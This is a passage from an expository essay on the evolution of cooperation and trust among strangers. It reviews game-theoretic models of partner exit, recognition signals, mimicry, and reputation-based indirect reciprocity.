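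In one simulation, 1,000 agents live in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. In each round, an agent seeks a partner either nearby or in an open market, where it is more likely to find a profitable partner. It trusts either agents who are not newcomers or agents who show signs of trustworthiness. Agents learn from their own payoffs and from successful neighbours. With little mobility, agents traded with neighbours and distrusted outsiders. With moderate mobility, they learned to judge which strangers to trust and entered the market. With very high mobility, trust collapsed because too few agents were trustworthy.

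In *A Replication That Failed*, Will and Hegselmann (2008) rebuilt Macy and Sato's model from its published description. They found that moderate mobility increased trust, but they did not find the collapse. Macy and Sato answered in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann* (2008) that neither effect appeared under all settings and that their simulations were only "existence proofs" of what could happen.

Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, then found in the original code that agents who had just moved did not update their willingness to enter the market until they had spent a full round in their new neighbourhood. When he removed this delay, mobility no longer affected trust in strangers. Macy and Sato responded by halving the rate at which agents learned. Trust in strangers then nearly doubled as the mobility rate rose from 0 to 0.2 and fell at higher rates, whereas in the original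 model it had started to fall only at 0.9.

The simulations therefore show that agents can learn to trust strangers through mobility, but the effect depends so much on how the agents learn that it cannot explain the difference between two countries. There is some evidence that people adjust to how easily others can change partners. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* reports that, in both the US and Japan, people who thought others had many chances to form new relationships were more inclined to reciprocate and less inclined to punish.

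### Exploiting one partner and moving on

The option to leave can make exploitation profitable, though it has mostly protected cooperators in the cases so far. Suppose everyone else cooperates with each new partner from the first round and leaves only if that partner defects. Finding another partner is free and immediate, and nobody learns what happened in earlier relationships. With w = 0.9, a player who cooperates with his first partner and stays earns 20. A player who exploits his first partner, leaves, and then cooperates with the second for good earns 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21. If he exploits a new partner in every round, he earns 30.

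This is true however high w is, because the next partner offers the same cooperation, so the opportunist loses nothing by leaving. Each meeting therefore has the incentives of a one-shot game, even though the players could go on meeting for years.

Suppose instead that new partners do not cooperate in their first round together, and cooperate from the second round if both have stayed. A new relationship is now worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. From the second round on, a player who cooperates can expect 20. If he exploits his partner once and starts again with someone else, he gets 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2, so he does better to cooperate. If he exploits every partner, he gets only 15.8, because he must go through a round without cooperation before each exploitation.

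Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara proved the general result in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009). When players can leave freely and take no record with them, there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round of every relationship. In some equilibria, they cooperate after a long enough *trust-building period*. The partners defect during this period, but as Graser and colleagues explain, they build trust by staying with each other.

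With the payoffs of the donation game, a waiting period of T rounds is long enough if

**w + w² + … + w^T > c/(b − c)**

With b = 3 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 1/2. One round of waiting is enough if w is above 0.5, and two rounds are enough if w is above 0.37. If w is 1/3 or less, no waiting period is long enough. The limit of 1/3 equals c/b, the same as for tit-for-tat without exit. Partners must wait longer when cooperation is less valuable, so if b were 1.5, they would have to wait three rounds even with w = 0.9.

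*Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, reports that something similar evolved without being built into the model. Agents chose and refused partners according to the payoffs they expected from them, and some populations settled into a pattern of a few defections followed by lasting cooperation. The paper also suggests that defectors can rove from partner to partner in a large population but risk isolation in a small one. A delay in finding a new partner lowers an opportunist's total, as a waiting period does. If he has to spend one round alone after leaving, his total again falls from 21 to 19.2, and everyone else can cooperate immediately.

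When new partners are easy to find, the option to leave reverses the advantage that a brave player had among suspicious tit-for-tat players. Among people who always wait one round, he loses 1 by doing a favour that changes nothing, and ends with 17 instead of 18. Someone must still risk cooperating in the second round with a partner who has so far only stayed.

### Starting small

New partners can exchange small favours in the first round, instead of doing nothing for each other, and then move on to larger ones. For example, a wholesaler may give a new shop a little credit before giving it more.

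Suppose the first favour is a fraction s of the usual size, so the giver loses s and the recipient gains 3s. A new relationship is then worth 18 + 2s. A player who exploits the first full-sized favour and starts again gets 3 + 0.9(18 + 2s) = 19.2 + 1.8s, which is less than the 20 from continuing to cooperate if s is below 4/9. Exploiting the small favour is even less worthwhile. New partners can therefore begin at up to 44 percent of full size, which raises the value of a new relationship from 18 to almost 18.9.

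No other schedule that deters opportunists can do better. Once partners are exchanging full-sized favours, an opportunist can take 3 and start again with someone new. To deter this, 3 plus 0.9 times the value of a new relationship must not exceed 20, the value of an established one. A new relationship must therefore be worth at least 1.1 less.

Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod's *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1997) considers another way to impose this cost, in which new partners exchange gifts before they start to cooperate. The gifts must cost more than they are worth to the recipients, because partners who swapped equal sums of money would lose nothing and could do the same with every new partner. With the payoffs used here, each partner must lose about 1.1 in the exchange. An honest pair can then cooperate fully from the first round, while an opportunist has to buy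 a new gift each time he changes partners.

### The cost to honest newcomers

These customs penalise every newcomer. In a population that follows the waiting rule, nobody is an opportunist, yet everyone treats each new partner as if he might be one. People who have lost a partner through death or a move can't prove they didn't run away, so they have to wait again. If chance ends one relationship in ten after each round, the population spends a tenth of its rounds without cooperating. A reliable record of past conduct, which nobody has here, could spare honest newcomers this treatment.

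Two honest newcomers would also prefer to skip the waiting period. But if every pair agreed to skip it, people would again benefit from exploiting a partner and leaving. The custom therefore works only if people follow it even when both partners would gain from an exception.

Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray found a more natural reason for caution in *Cooperation in Community Interaction without Information Flows* (1996). In their model, some people are too short-sighted ever to cooperate, so a sensible person starts with a small test of a new partner. Short-sighted people also make it risky to look for a new partner, which gives everyone else a reason to keep the one they have.

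The donation game shows how opportunists can do this even without a waiting period. Suppose some players cooperate at once and leave anyone who defects, while the rest defect and leave after every round. One pair in ten also separates by chance after each round, and everyone without a partner gets a new one immediately. Cooperators spread once they exceed about 9 percent of the population and keep spreading until they reach about 91 percent. The remaining 9 percent are opportunists, who then earn as much as the cooperators.

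Opportunists make up 39 percent of those looking for a partner at that point, because cooperators who find each other stop looking. A cooperator's partner cooperates 94 percent of the time, and an opportunist's partner 61 percent. The difference, 1/3, is the assortment that cooperators needed in the one-shot donation game, and here it results solely from players leaving their partners.

Everyone in this mixed population earns about 1.82 per round, compared with 1.80 in a population with no opportunists where everyone waits one round with each new partner. This small gain illustrates the title of a 2015 paper by Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Nobue Suzuki, *Efficiency may improve when defectors exist*. Anyone who refused everyone looking for a partner because of the opportunists would turn away three honest people for every two opportunists.

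### Does exit increase cooperation overall?

Graser and colleagues compared evolving populations of 100 players with and without the option to leave. Strategies were machines like those in García and van Veelen's simulations, except that a machine could also have states in which the player leaves. They varied the benefit b from 1 to 6 times c, and the continuation probability from 0.01 to 0.95. For every combination, the rate of cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it, and on average it was 42 percent higher. They caution that the exact figure depends on the range of benefits they chose.

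Exit makes it easier to escape from universal defection. Among people who always defect, those who leave after each round do as well as those who stay, so they can spread by drift. Once everyone leaves, a new kind of player can appear who defects in the first round, stays, and cooperates only if his partner has stayed too. He earns 0 with the others, as they do with each other, because they leave before he ever cooperates. But when two such players meet, they both stay and cooperate. This gives them an advantage without needing a minimum share of the population or a minimum w, whereas tit-for-tat players need 5.6 percent of the population to spread.

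This player could also displace the opportunists in the mixed population above. He takes as much as they do from people who cooperate at once, and does better than they do when he meets his own kind. When players can leave, a cautious strategy may therefore be better at starting cooperation than a brave one, because a partner's decision to stay gives some evidence about him before anyone has to do a favour.

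The other reason is assortment. When people leave defectors but stay with cooperators, defectors keep returning to the pool of people looking for partners, where they increasingly meet each other. In the simulations, assortment made it harder for defectors to take over after some players had lost the ability to punish. Cooperation still wasn't permanent, because players who never leave can spread by random drift, just as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players.

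Graser and colleagues assumed that players never make mistakes, but being able to leave may also limit the damage when they do. After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players who stay together can expect payoffs of 11.1 and 8.9. If they instead part and each waits one round with a new partner, the one who defected can expect 19.2 and the other 15.2. This again assumes that a new partner is easy to find. In a village where everyone else is already paired off, parting after a single mistake could leave both of them far worse off than forgiving it.

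## Can trustworthy strangers recognise one another?

When players can leave, a partner who stays gives some evidence of his intentions, but only after a round together. Travellers who meet once need evidence before either acts, and they can rely only on what they see and hear of each other, such as a face, an accent or a nervous manner. If trustworthy people look or sound even slightly different from opportunists, they could cooperate with each other and refuse everyone else.

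### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier used this possibility to answer Hobbes's Foole. He compared two kinds of rational person. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever benefits him most given what others are doing, so he breaks an agreement whenever he would gain from it. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people he judges likely to do the same, even when he would gain more by cheating them, and defects against everyone else.

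Gauthier asked which kind of person it would be rational to become. If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would always cooperate with each other and straightforward maximisers would have nobody to cheat. If dispositions were invisible, straightforward maximisers would do better. Gauthier thought that people are *translucent*, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but still make mistakes.

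Whether constraint pays therefore depends on how often people judge correctly. Let r now be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and call the rest opportunists. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that an opportunist fools one of them and exploits him. Otherwise both defect and get 0. With b = 3 and c = 1:

- a constrained maximiser earns 2rp − (1 − r)q on average
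- an opportunist earns 3rq

Constrained maximisers do better if p/q > (1 + 2r)/(2r). The same condition applies if two of them can misjudge each other separately, but p is then the chance that one trusts the other.

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | If p = 0.9, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 | 58% |
| 50% | 2 | 45% |
| 25% | 3 | 30% |
| 10% | 6 | 15% |
| 1% | 51 | 1.8% |

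The required ratio rises as constrained maximisers become rarer because they meet more opportunists for every fellow constrained maximiser. When they make up 10 percent of the population, a constrained maximiser meets 10 fellows and 90 opportunists among 100 partners. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.15, he gains 2 from each of 9 fellows and loses 1 to each of 13.5 opportunists, for a net gain of 4.5. An opportunist fools 1.5 of the 10 constrained maximisers he meets and also gains 4.5.

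The constrained maximisers in this example receive help only 7.5 percentage points more often than opportunists do. They can manage with less than the 33 points that unconditional cooperators needed, because they refuse to help most of their partners and so seldom lose anything by helping.

To spread, constrained maximisers need to recognise each other most reliably when they are rarest, which is also when they have had the least practice. If they are three times as likely to trust one another as to trust an opportunist, they spread only once they make up a quarter of the population. Below that share, Gauthier's argument counts against his own conclusion, since a rational person surrounded by opportunists would do better to remain an opportunist.

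### Emotions that are hard to fake

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy commit people to acts that a calculating person would avoid, and that these emotions may make people's dispositions visible. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a stranger won't do it even when nobody would find out. This costs him money at the time, but if the emotion shows in his face or voice, strangers will choose to deal with him.

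Frank's honest person has inherited or learned feelings that make him honest, and these feelings persist because they attract partners. Gauthier's honest person, by contrast, adopts honesty because it benefits him.

The argument requires these signs to be involuntary, or at least hard to produce on purpose. Few people can blush at will, for example, though they can smile when they like. Frank suggested that such signs began as side effects, which would explain how anyone came to notice them before there was a benefit in showing them. If strong feeling already changes skin colour or vocal pitch for some physical reason, observers can learn what the change means without anyone having to develop the sign for their benefit.

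### The secret handshake

In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson showed how a sign could start cooperation among people who all defect. Suppose a few newcomers make an unfamiliar gesture when they meet someone, cooperate with anyone who makes it too, and defect against everyone else. The others neither make the gesture nor respond to it. Two newcomers who meet earn 2 each, while people earn 0 in every other meeting. The newcomers can therefore spread however small their starting share. In Gauthier's terms, q is 0, so p/q is infinite.

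Robson called the gesture a *secret handshake*, and it works only while it is secret. A mimic who makes the gesture and then defects earns 3 from each newcomer, whereas newcomers earn 2 from one another. If newcomers make up a share h of the population and mimics a share m, the mimics' average payoff always exceeds the newcomers' by h + m.

Suppose the newcomers start at 1 percent of the population and the mimics at 0.01 percent. Under the replicator dynamics, the newcomers peak at about 65 percent, when the mimics have reached 20 percent. The newcomers then decline towards zero, and the mimics end up with 99 percent. Nearly everyone now makes the gesture and almost nobody cooperates, so a new attempt at cooperation would need a new gesture.

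Mimicry causes this collapse only because the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In Moehler's assurance game, a mimic who defects against a cooperator gets 3, but would get 4 by cooperating. A handshake could therefore move that population from war to peace and keep it there. If Hobbes's people lacked only assurance, a credible handshake would be enough to help them, but the Foole would learn the handshake and use it to exploit cooperators.

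Some signs are harder to separate from the behaviour they indicate. Biologists use the term *green beard* for a gene, or a set of genes inherited together, that gives its bearers a visible mark and makes them help others with the mark. A mimic would have to inherit the mark without the helping behaviour. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) cites research on social amoebae, single-celled organisms that gather into groups, in which cooperation depends on compatibility across several recognition types rather than an exact match. It treats exact recognition as a useful limiting case, because real recognition often relies on several cues and on learning or context.

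Even when defectors can carry the same mark as cooperators, cooperators may escape them by changing their mark. *Evolution of cooperation by phenotypic similarity* (Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2008) models a population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Cooperators help only those who look similar to them, while defectors help nobody. Children usually look and behave like their parents, but sometimes they look slightly different. A cooperator's descendants can therefore come to look different from the defectors who resembled their ancestor, and form a new group whose members help one another. Defectors eventually appear in that group too, so cooperation depends on new appearances continuing to arise.

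### Binmore's objection

Ken Binmore calls the belief that people can reliably see each other's strategic dispositions the *Transparent Disposition Fallacy*. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) attributes it to both Gauthier and Frank. He adds that Charles Darwin considered the idea at length in his book on emotional expression and rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists do. As evidence against the belief, Binmore points to newspaper reports of successful deceit.

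Newspaper reports of swindles are weaker evidence than Binmore suggests. They show that q is above zero, which Gauthier and Frank accept. If half the population are constrained maximisers and p is 0.9, two in five opportunists can fool them and they still come out ahead. Newspapers also have little reason to report swindles that failed because the intended victim distrusted the swindler on sight.

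The game theorists' reason is harder to answer. Whenever people reward a sign of trustworthiness, opportunists who show the sign do better than those who don't, so q will rise over time. Measuring how well people detect cheats today would not settle whether trustworthy people can survive, because selection also makes cheats harder to detect. Gauthier and Frank need to explain why acquiring the sign would be unprofitable for an opportunist.

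### Costly signals and costly scrutiny

A sign deters mimics if showing it lowers an opportunist's payoff sufficiently more than an honest person's. Suppose that everyone who shows the sign cooperates with everyone else who shows it. Before the sign's effect is counted, an honest person earns 2 per meeting and a mimic earns 3, so the sign must lower the mimic's payoff by at least 1 more per meeting than the honest person's. It must also lower the honest person's payoff by less than 2, or honest people would do better without it.

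This favours signs that people have to produce anew each time. An honest person's sympathy may show without effort, while an opportunist has to act it out at every meeting. Signs that people acquire once and keep, such as an accent or a tattoo, are less reliable. If such a sign lasts for 100 meetings, a mimic gains an extra 100 from it, so to deter him, acquiring it would have to reduce his payoff by at least 100 more than it reduces an honest person's.

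An expensive sign can distinguish honest people from cheats only if it costs cheats more. Carmichael and MacLeod's gifts deter cheats only because a cheat has to buy more of them than an honest person does. If travellers never met the same person twice, they would all have to buy a new gift each time, and cheats would still earn 1 more than honest travellers.

Frank also considered what happens when people can detect mimics, but only with effort. Suppose a cooperator can find out for certain whether his partner is an opportunist, but doing so lowers his payoff by 0.2. If he doesn't check, he has to trust everyone. Checking spares him a loss of 1 whenever his partner is an opportunist, so it is worthwhile only if more than 20 percent of people are opportunists.

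While all cooperators check, opportunists earn nothing. Cooperators earn 2r − 0.2, so they spread if they start above 10 percent of the population. Once they pass 80 percent, they do better without checking, so they stop. Opportunists then do better than cooperators and increase until checking becomes worthwhile again. The population settles at 80 percent cooperators and 20 percent opportunists. Frank used a similar argument to explain why honest and dishonest people coexist.

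The mixture lasts only if cooperators react quickly to the number of opportunists. If checking is itself an inherited habit, people who trust everyone spread among those who check, because they don't lose 0.2 of their payoff by checking. Under the replicator dynamics, cooperators who check then recover too slowly, and opportunists eventually take over.

### When evolution shapes preferences

A person who checks only when it is worthwhile is making a choice, but the agents in most evolutionary models cannot choose. Economists have combined choice with selection by assuming that people inherit preferences instead of strategies. They then choose what they prefer, and the material results of their choices determine which preferences spread. Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt applied this *indirect evolutionary approach* to the trust game in 1994.

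*Personal Relationships and the Evolution of Trust* (Schliffke, 2009) sets out their model and extends it. Each person has a private parameter m, which lowers the satisfaction he gets from exploiting someone's trust. With the payoffs used here, he is trustworthy if m is above 1, since keeping the 3 then feels worse than returning the favour and ending with 2. But m doesn't affect his material payoff, so in a single exchange he ends with 1 less than if he had exploited the trust.

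If everyone can see everyone else's m, first movers trust only trustworthy people. A trustworthy second mover earns 2 and an opportunist earns 0. The two types do equally well as first movers, because both know whom to trust. Trustworthy people therefore take over, whatever their starting share.

If nobody can see m but everyone knows what share of people are trustworthy, first movers trust strangers when that share exceeds one third. Opportunists then earn 3 as second movers and trustworthy people earn 2, so the trustworthy share falls until it reaches one third and first movers stop trusting. When people inherited the habit of trusting first, they were slow to lose it, and the trustworthy share fell to 7 percent in one example. It falls less here because first movers calculate whether to trust, but Güth and Kliemt found that it falls further if they occasionally trust by mistake.

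Schliffke then supposes that people know their partner's type in a fraction λ of meetings but not in the rest. When trustworthy people are common enough for strangers to trust each other, they earn 2 more than opportunists in each meeting where their type is known and 1 less in each of the others. They continue to spread if 2λ − (1 − λ) is positive, which requires λ to exceed 1/3, or c/b in general. If λ is lower, the trustworthy share settles at one third.

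When fewer than a third of people are trustworthy, nobody trusts an unknown partner, so a conscience is no disadvantage among strangers and is still an advantage among people who know each other. Trustworthiness can therefore spread from a tiny share even if λ is small. Gauthier's constrained maximisers had the most trouble spreading when they were rare, because they often trusted the wrong people. In Schliffke's model, a first mover never makes that mistake with a partner he knows, and he can refuse to trust one he doesn't.

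People with a conscience can lose this advantage by assuming that others have one too. If trustworthy first movers trust strangers even when most are opportunists, they lose money that a cautious person would keep. With these payoffs, trustworthy people can then spread from a very small share of the population only if λ is above 1/3. Schliffke concludes that trustworthy people survive if they understand the game they are playing, but a tendency to trust can reduce their numbers.

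Schliffke's known partners are friends, colleagues and others about whom people have reliable information. A known partner can be someone they have never met, since the information could come from someone else. But λ measures how often people have such information, and the model doesn't explain how they could get it from a stranger's face.

Evolution can favour spite over kindness when people can see one another's preferences. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake, where each person's effort reduces the other's catch. If both care only about their own payoff, each makes an effort of 4 and earns 16. If one also dislikes the other's success, he increases his effort to 4.52. The other sees that he is spiteful and finds it best to cut back to 3.87. The spiteful person then earns about 16.02 and the other about 14.98.

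Spite can therefore invade a population of people who care only about their own payoff. Like a conscience in the trust game, spite raises a person's payoff because others act differently when they see it. As spite becomes common, everyone's payoff falls, since two spiteful people earn only about 14.8 each. Mimics would do well here too, since someone who only looked spiteful could fish a little less than a truly spiteful person and earn about 16.26.

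If nobody can see preferences, a spiteful or conscientious person has no such effect on his partner's choices. He gives up some of his own payoff, so selection works against him under random matching.

### Can better deception lead to more cooperation?

On one account, human intelligence evolved largely for competition within groups. Psychologists call this kind of intelligence *Machiavellian*, and it includes skill at misleading others and at working out what they intend. Orbell, Morikawa and colleagues (2004), in *“Machiavellian” Intelligence as a Basis for the Evolution of Cooperative Dispositions*, simulated how these skills and cooperative dispositions evolve together. In their simulations, selection for the skills could let cooperative dispositions spread even in conditions that were otherwise bad for cooperation, and could lead to populations that were highly cooperative on average.

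The finding makes sense if the same intelligence that helps an opportunist deceive also helps a cooperator detect the deception. The cooperator's success depends on the ratio p/q, which can rise while both sides become cleverer. Orbell and colleagues conclude that a good design for a political animal combines Machiavellian intelligence and a strong cooperative disposition with modest mistrust. The modest mistrust fits the calculations above, in which trustworthy people who trusted too easily did worse.

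They also distinguish whether an act is rational from whether a disposition suits the environment in which it evolved. Cooperating with a stranger can be a mistake on a particular occasion and still come from a disposition that does well on average. An evolutionary result of this kind doesn't help Gauthier show that the act itself is rational, which was his aim.

In Marco Janssen's model, agents have to learn which of several symbols indicate trustworthiness. They can also withdraw before playing, according to *Evolution of cooperation with strangers*, an entry in CoMSES Net's online model library.

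Having many symbols makes mimicry harder. With one symbol that is either on or off, an opportunist has an even chance of matching trustworthy people by accident, but with ten there are 1,024 combinations. If he finds the right combination, the trustworthy people he cheats can learn to rely on other symbols, though they have to learn at least as fast as opportunists can copy.

When players meet repeatedly, their moves can also serve as signs, as with the opening sequences that Knight and colleagues found. Some of these sequences emerged from evolutionary training without anyone designing them. A mimic who copies the sequence can exploit a partner once, but the partner can then retaliate, which a traveller who meets the mimic only once cannot do.

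### Cooperative acts without cooperative people

Simulations with mimics also show that a high rate of cooperation is poor evidence of trustworthiness. In a hypothetical model, 100 agents meet in random pairs. Cooperators recognise defectors perfectly, refuse to help them and give up some of their own payoff to punish them. Cooperation rises to nearly 100 percent, and nearly all the agents are cooperators.

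In this version of the model, each agent has a score for mimicry and another for detecting it. A mimic defects if he can fool his partner and cooperates if he can't. Over 100,000 generations, the median rate of cooperation was 82 percent, yet agents disposed to defect usually outnumbered those disposed to cooperate. Many of the cooperative acts came from mimics who had met partners they couldn't fool.

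In a third version, some mimics could also defect without their victims noticing, so nobody punished them. The median rate of cooperation fell to 60 percent. These figures depend on the model's costs and mutation rates, but they illustrate a general difficulty with judging people by their conduct. Opportunists who have no chance to cheat look just like trustworthy people until they find a new way to do it.

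### Does responding to different opponents make reciprocity unnecessary?

The physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel propose that recognition alone can be enough for cooperation to emerge. Their paper, *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), reports high levels of cooperation without assuming kinship, population structure or "explicit reciprocal arrangements". An agent's willingness to cooperate only has to vary with the opponent, for example with the opponent's appearance and patterns of behaviour.

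Morozov explained the model in a Nautilus interview, *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). Two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get nothing, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 20 and the cooperator loses 10. This is a donation game with a benefit of 20 and a cost of 10. If each agent has a single probability of cooperating with everyone, cooperation collapses within about 500 generations. In the new model, agents belong to recognisable groups and can have a different probability of cooperating with each group. An agent might cooperate with its own group and one other but defect against a third.

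These differences are enough to start cooperation because a group that others happen to treat well earns more and spreads. As it grows, its members meet each other more often, so its success depends more on how they treat one another. Morozov describes societies that collapse because members of the dominant group do not cooperate among themselves. When they do cooperate, the population stays on a plateau until a new mutant group begins to outcompete them. After a chaotic transition, another group becomes dominant.

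If the members of a group always help each other, each earns 10 per meeting. A newcomer from an unfamiliar group who never helps them, but whom they help with probability z, earns 20z, so he can spread only if z is above 1/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit would be 2/3. If the members don't help each other, they earn 0, so such a newcomer can spread if they help him at all.

AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a press release from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes thousands of simulations in which populations repeatedly became highly cooperative. It includes a graph of two populations over 2,000 generations. One switched to nearly complete cooperation and stayed there, while the other became selfish.

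Some older models already let individuals treat partners differently. Tit-for-tat responds to each partner's last move, and a 2008 model by Antal and colleagues let cooperation depend on a partner's appearance. Morozov told Nautilus that older models had to give each individual one probability of cooperating with everybody, unless they added devices such as reputation scores, but that isn't true of the field as a whole. Morozov and Feigel's model seems new in that the pattern of who helps whom can evolve without a built-in rule to help similar or cooperative partners.

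According to the press release, cooperation doesn't require reputation or repeated favours. This claim goes further than the paper, in which the mechanism "requires consistent opponent recognition during multiple encounters". This requirement can be understood in two ways, which have different implications for Hobbes's problem.

Agents who respond only to an opponent's visible group need no memory of him and may never have met him. They only have to treat members of his group the same way each time. This is not reciprocity, because an agent could go on helping a group that never helps him. It also requires less than reciprocity would, since nobody has to find out what anyone did earlier.

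Agents that respond to an opponent's past behaviour can evolve to help those who have helped them, which is reciprocity even if nobody programmed it in. Morozov said in the interview that agents base their liking for others on a history of interactions as well as on appearance. In Rutgers University's *A Rutgers-led study offers a hopeful twist on a classic game theory problem*, he describes the requirement as "remember who you interacted with and react in the same way". The researchers also had neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples, play repeated games. Cooperation among such players could come from reciprocity, as it does in tit-for-tat.

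The paper makes a reasonable case that evolution can produce cooperation without an explicit rule of reciprocity. It doesn't show that reciprocity is absent from every version of the model, and it doesn't cover travellers who meet once and can't tell one kind of person from another.

Robson's mimics are also a problem for the version based on appearance. A mutant who keeps the dominant group's appearance but stops helping still receives everything its members do, whereas one who looks unfamiliar can't count on their help. At first, the mimic earns 20 per meeting while the members earn 10. Morozov mentions that agents might hide or blur their recognisable features to win, but leaves such deception to future research.

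## Can reputation replace a shared past?

A mimic who cheats a traveller he never sees again may still have to deal with the traveller's neighbours. Suppose strangers belong to one population and meet a randomly drawn partner in each round. Two people may never meet again, but everyone expects to deal with many others. Hobbes's reply to the Foole works only in a population like this. The chance that the whole population plays another round is now w = 0.9.

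### When a defection comes back

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can deter defection and sustain cooperation even when each member knows only what has happened to him. His players follow a *contagion strategy*, cooperating until someone defects in one of their meetings and then defecting against everybody. They can't identify the person who cheated them, so they punish whoever they meet next. Defection spreads this way until the original defector meets people who defect against him.

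In a village of 100, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. About half the village defects by the seventh round and nearly everyone by the tenth. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first defector earns about 14.4 in total, compared with 20 if he had cooperated.

Because defection spreads so fast, the village can grow a good deal before this stops working. In a town of 1,000 the first defector earns 18.9, and he starts to profit only when the town reaches about 2,000. In a population of a million, w would have to be about 0.945, which means an average of 18 rounds.

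Patience creates a different problem. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, points out that a player who has just been cheated may prefer to go on cooperating, because this slows the spread of defection. In the village of 100, defecting in the next round raises the first victim's payoff in that round by 1, but lowers his later payoff by about 0.7 when w is 0.9 and by about 1.2 when w is 0.99. A very patient victim would therefore keep cooperating, which removes the threat that deterred the defector. Kandori's solution requires the loss from being exploited to be large enough that a victim won't risk cooperating again, and the necessary loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

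Glenn Ellison found a better solution in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each round, a public random event may trigger an amnesty, after which all players cooperate again. As Pei explains, the incentives depend only on w multiplied by the chance that no amnesty occurs. If w is 0.99, an amnesty after about one round in eleven lowers the product to 0.9, and victims are willing to punish again.

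An amnesty also repairs the damage from mistakes. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, there is a 63 percent chance that somebody in the village makes a mistake in the first round, and without an amnesty that one mistake ends cooperation for good. But an amnesty can't reform a person who always defects. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, argue that a large population will almost certainly contain a few such people. Its members will then suspect that defection is already spreading, even if nobody has cheated them yet. Heller and Mohlin add that people in experiments don't seem to follow contagion strategies.

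The evolutionary problem is worse. A constant defector in the village of 100 earns 14.4, while his neighbours average only about 9.5 because the collapse of cooperation hurts them too. He would have earned more by cooperating, which is enough to deter someone who calculates, but villagers who copy whoever is doing best will copy him. Selection works against him only if people compare themselves with other villages, where cooperation has survived.

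Contagion also fits Hobbes's covenant poorly. A buyer cheated by one seller has little reason to refuse the next, since most sellers are still honest and refusing gains her nothing. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) shows that communities can still cooperate in such games, but only with an initial trust-building phase.

### Helping people who have helped others

Under contagion, people punish the innocent because they don't know who is guilty. With some information about their partners, they can refuse help only to those who have refused others. This is *indirect reciprocity*, in which I help you and someone else helps me because I did.

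Suppose each person is in good or bad standing, and a partner knows which with probability q. A *discriminator* helps everyone except those he knows to be in bad standing. Among discriminators, a defector in bad standing gets help only from partners who don't know his standing, so he earns b(1 − q) per round. The discriminators earn b − c, so they do better if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to **q > c/b**.

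With the payoffs used here, strangers must know each other's standing more than a third of the time. If we also count the defector's first meeting, when he has no record, the condition becomes wq > c/b, and q must exceed 37 percent when w is 0.9. Tit-for-tat players had to recognise a returning cheat equally often, because the cheat fares the same whether his old victim remembers him or a new partner has heard of him.

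Discriminators must make up more than (1 − q)/(2q) of the population to spread among defectors, again leaving aside first meetings. When q is 0.9, the threshold is 5.6 percent, the same share that tit-for-tat needed when w was 0.9. When q is 0.5, the threshold is half the population, because discriminators waste so many favours on defectors they haven't heard of.

### Why refusing a cheat must not count as cheating

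This calculation assumes that a discriminator keeps his good standing when he refuses to help a defector. Whether he does depends on how people judge each other.

In the 1990s, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest rule, *image scoring*. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that this rule judges a person by whether he helped, regardless of whom he was asked to help. Someone who refuses to help a known defector therefore looks like a defector himself. Suppose his image depends only on his last act. Refusing saves him 1 now, but with probability q his next partner will know he refused and withhold a favour worth 3. If q is above 1/3, he loses more than he saves on average.

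Whenever a good image is valuable enough to make people help, it is also too valuable to risk by refusing to help a defector. People who help everybody therefore do better than discriminators, who refuse defectors. As unconditional helpers replace discriminators, defectors get help more easily.

Mistakes add to the trouble. If everyone knows everyone's last act and 1 percent of intended favours fail, each failure leads to a refusal, which leads to another refusal by somebody else. The share of people with a good image then falls by 1 percent each round and halves in 69 rounds. If people know the images of only 90 percent of their partners, the share levels off at about 91 percent, because they help the others anyway.

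*Standing* rules correct this by considering the recipient's label. In the version that Heller and Mohlin attribute to Sugden's 1986 book and to Kandori, a person gets a bad label only if he defects against someone with a good one. People can therefore refuse to help a defector without losing their good standing. If a person in bad standing can also recover by helping someone in good standing, he loses about one favour after a mistake, and the mistake has no further effect. If 1 percent of favours fail, only about 1 percent of people are in bad standing at any time.

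Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation going despite errors. Their rules could take account of the donor's act, his previous standing and the recipient's standing. Each rule has to judge eight possible cases and say how to act in four, which gives 4,096 combinations. Eight of them did well, and became known as the *leading eight*. They agree on the following:

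- Helping a person in good standing earns good standing, even for someone who was in bad standing before.
- Refusing a person in good standing earns bad standing.
- A person in good standing who refuses someone in bad standing keeps his good name.

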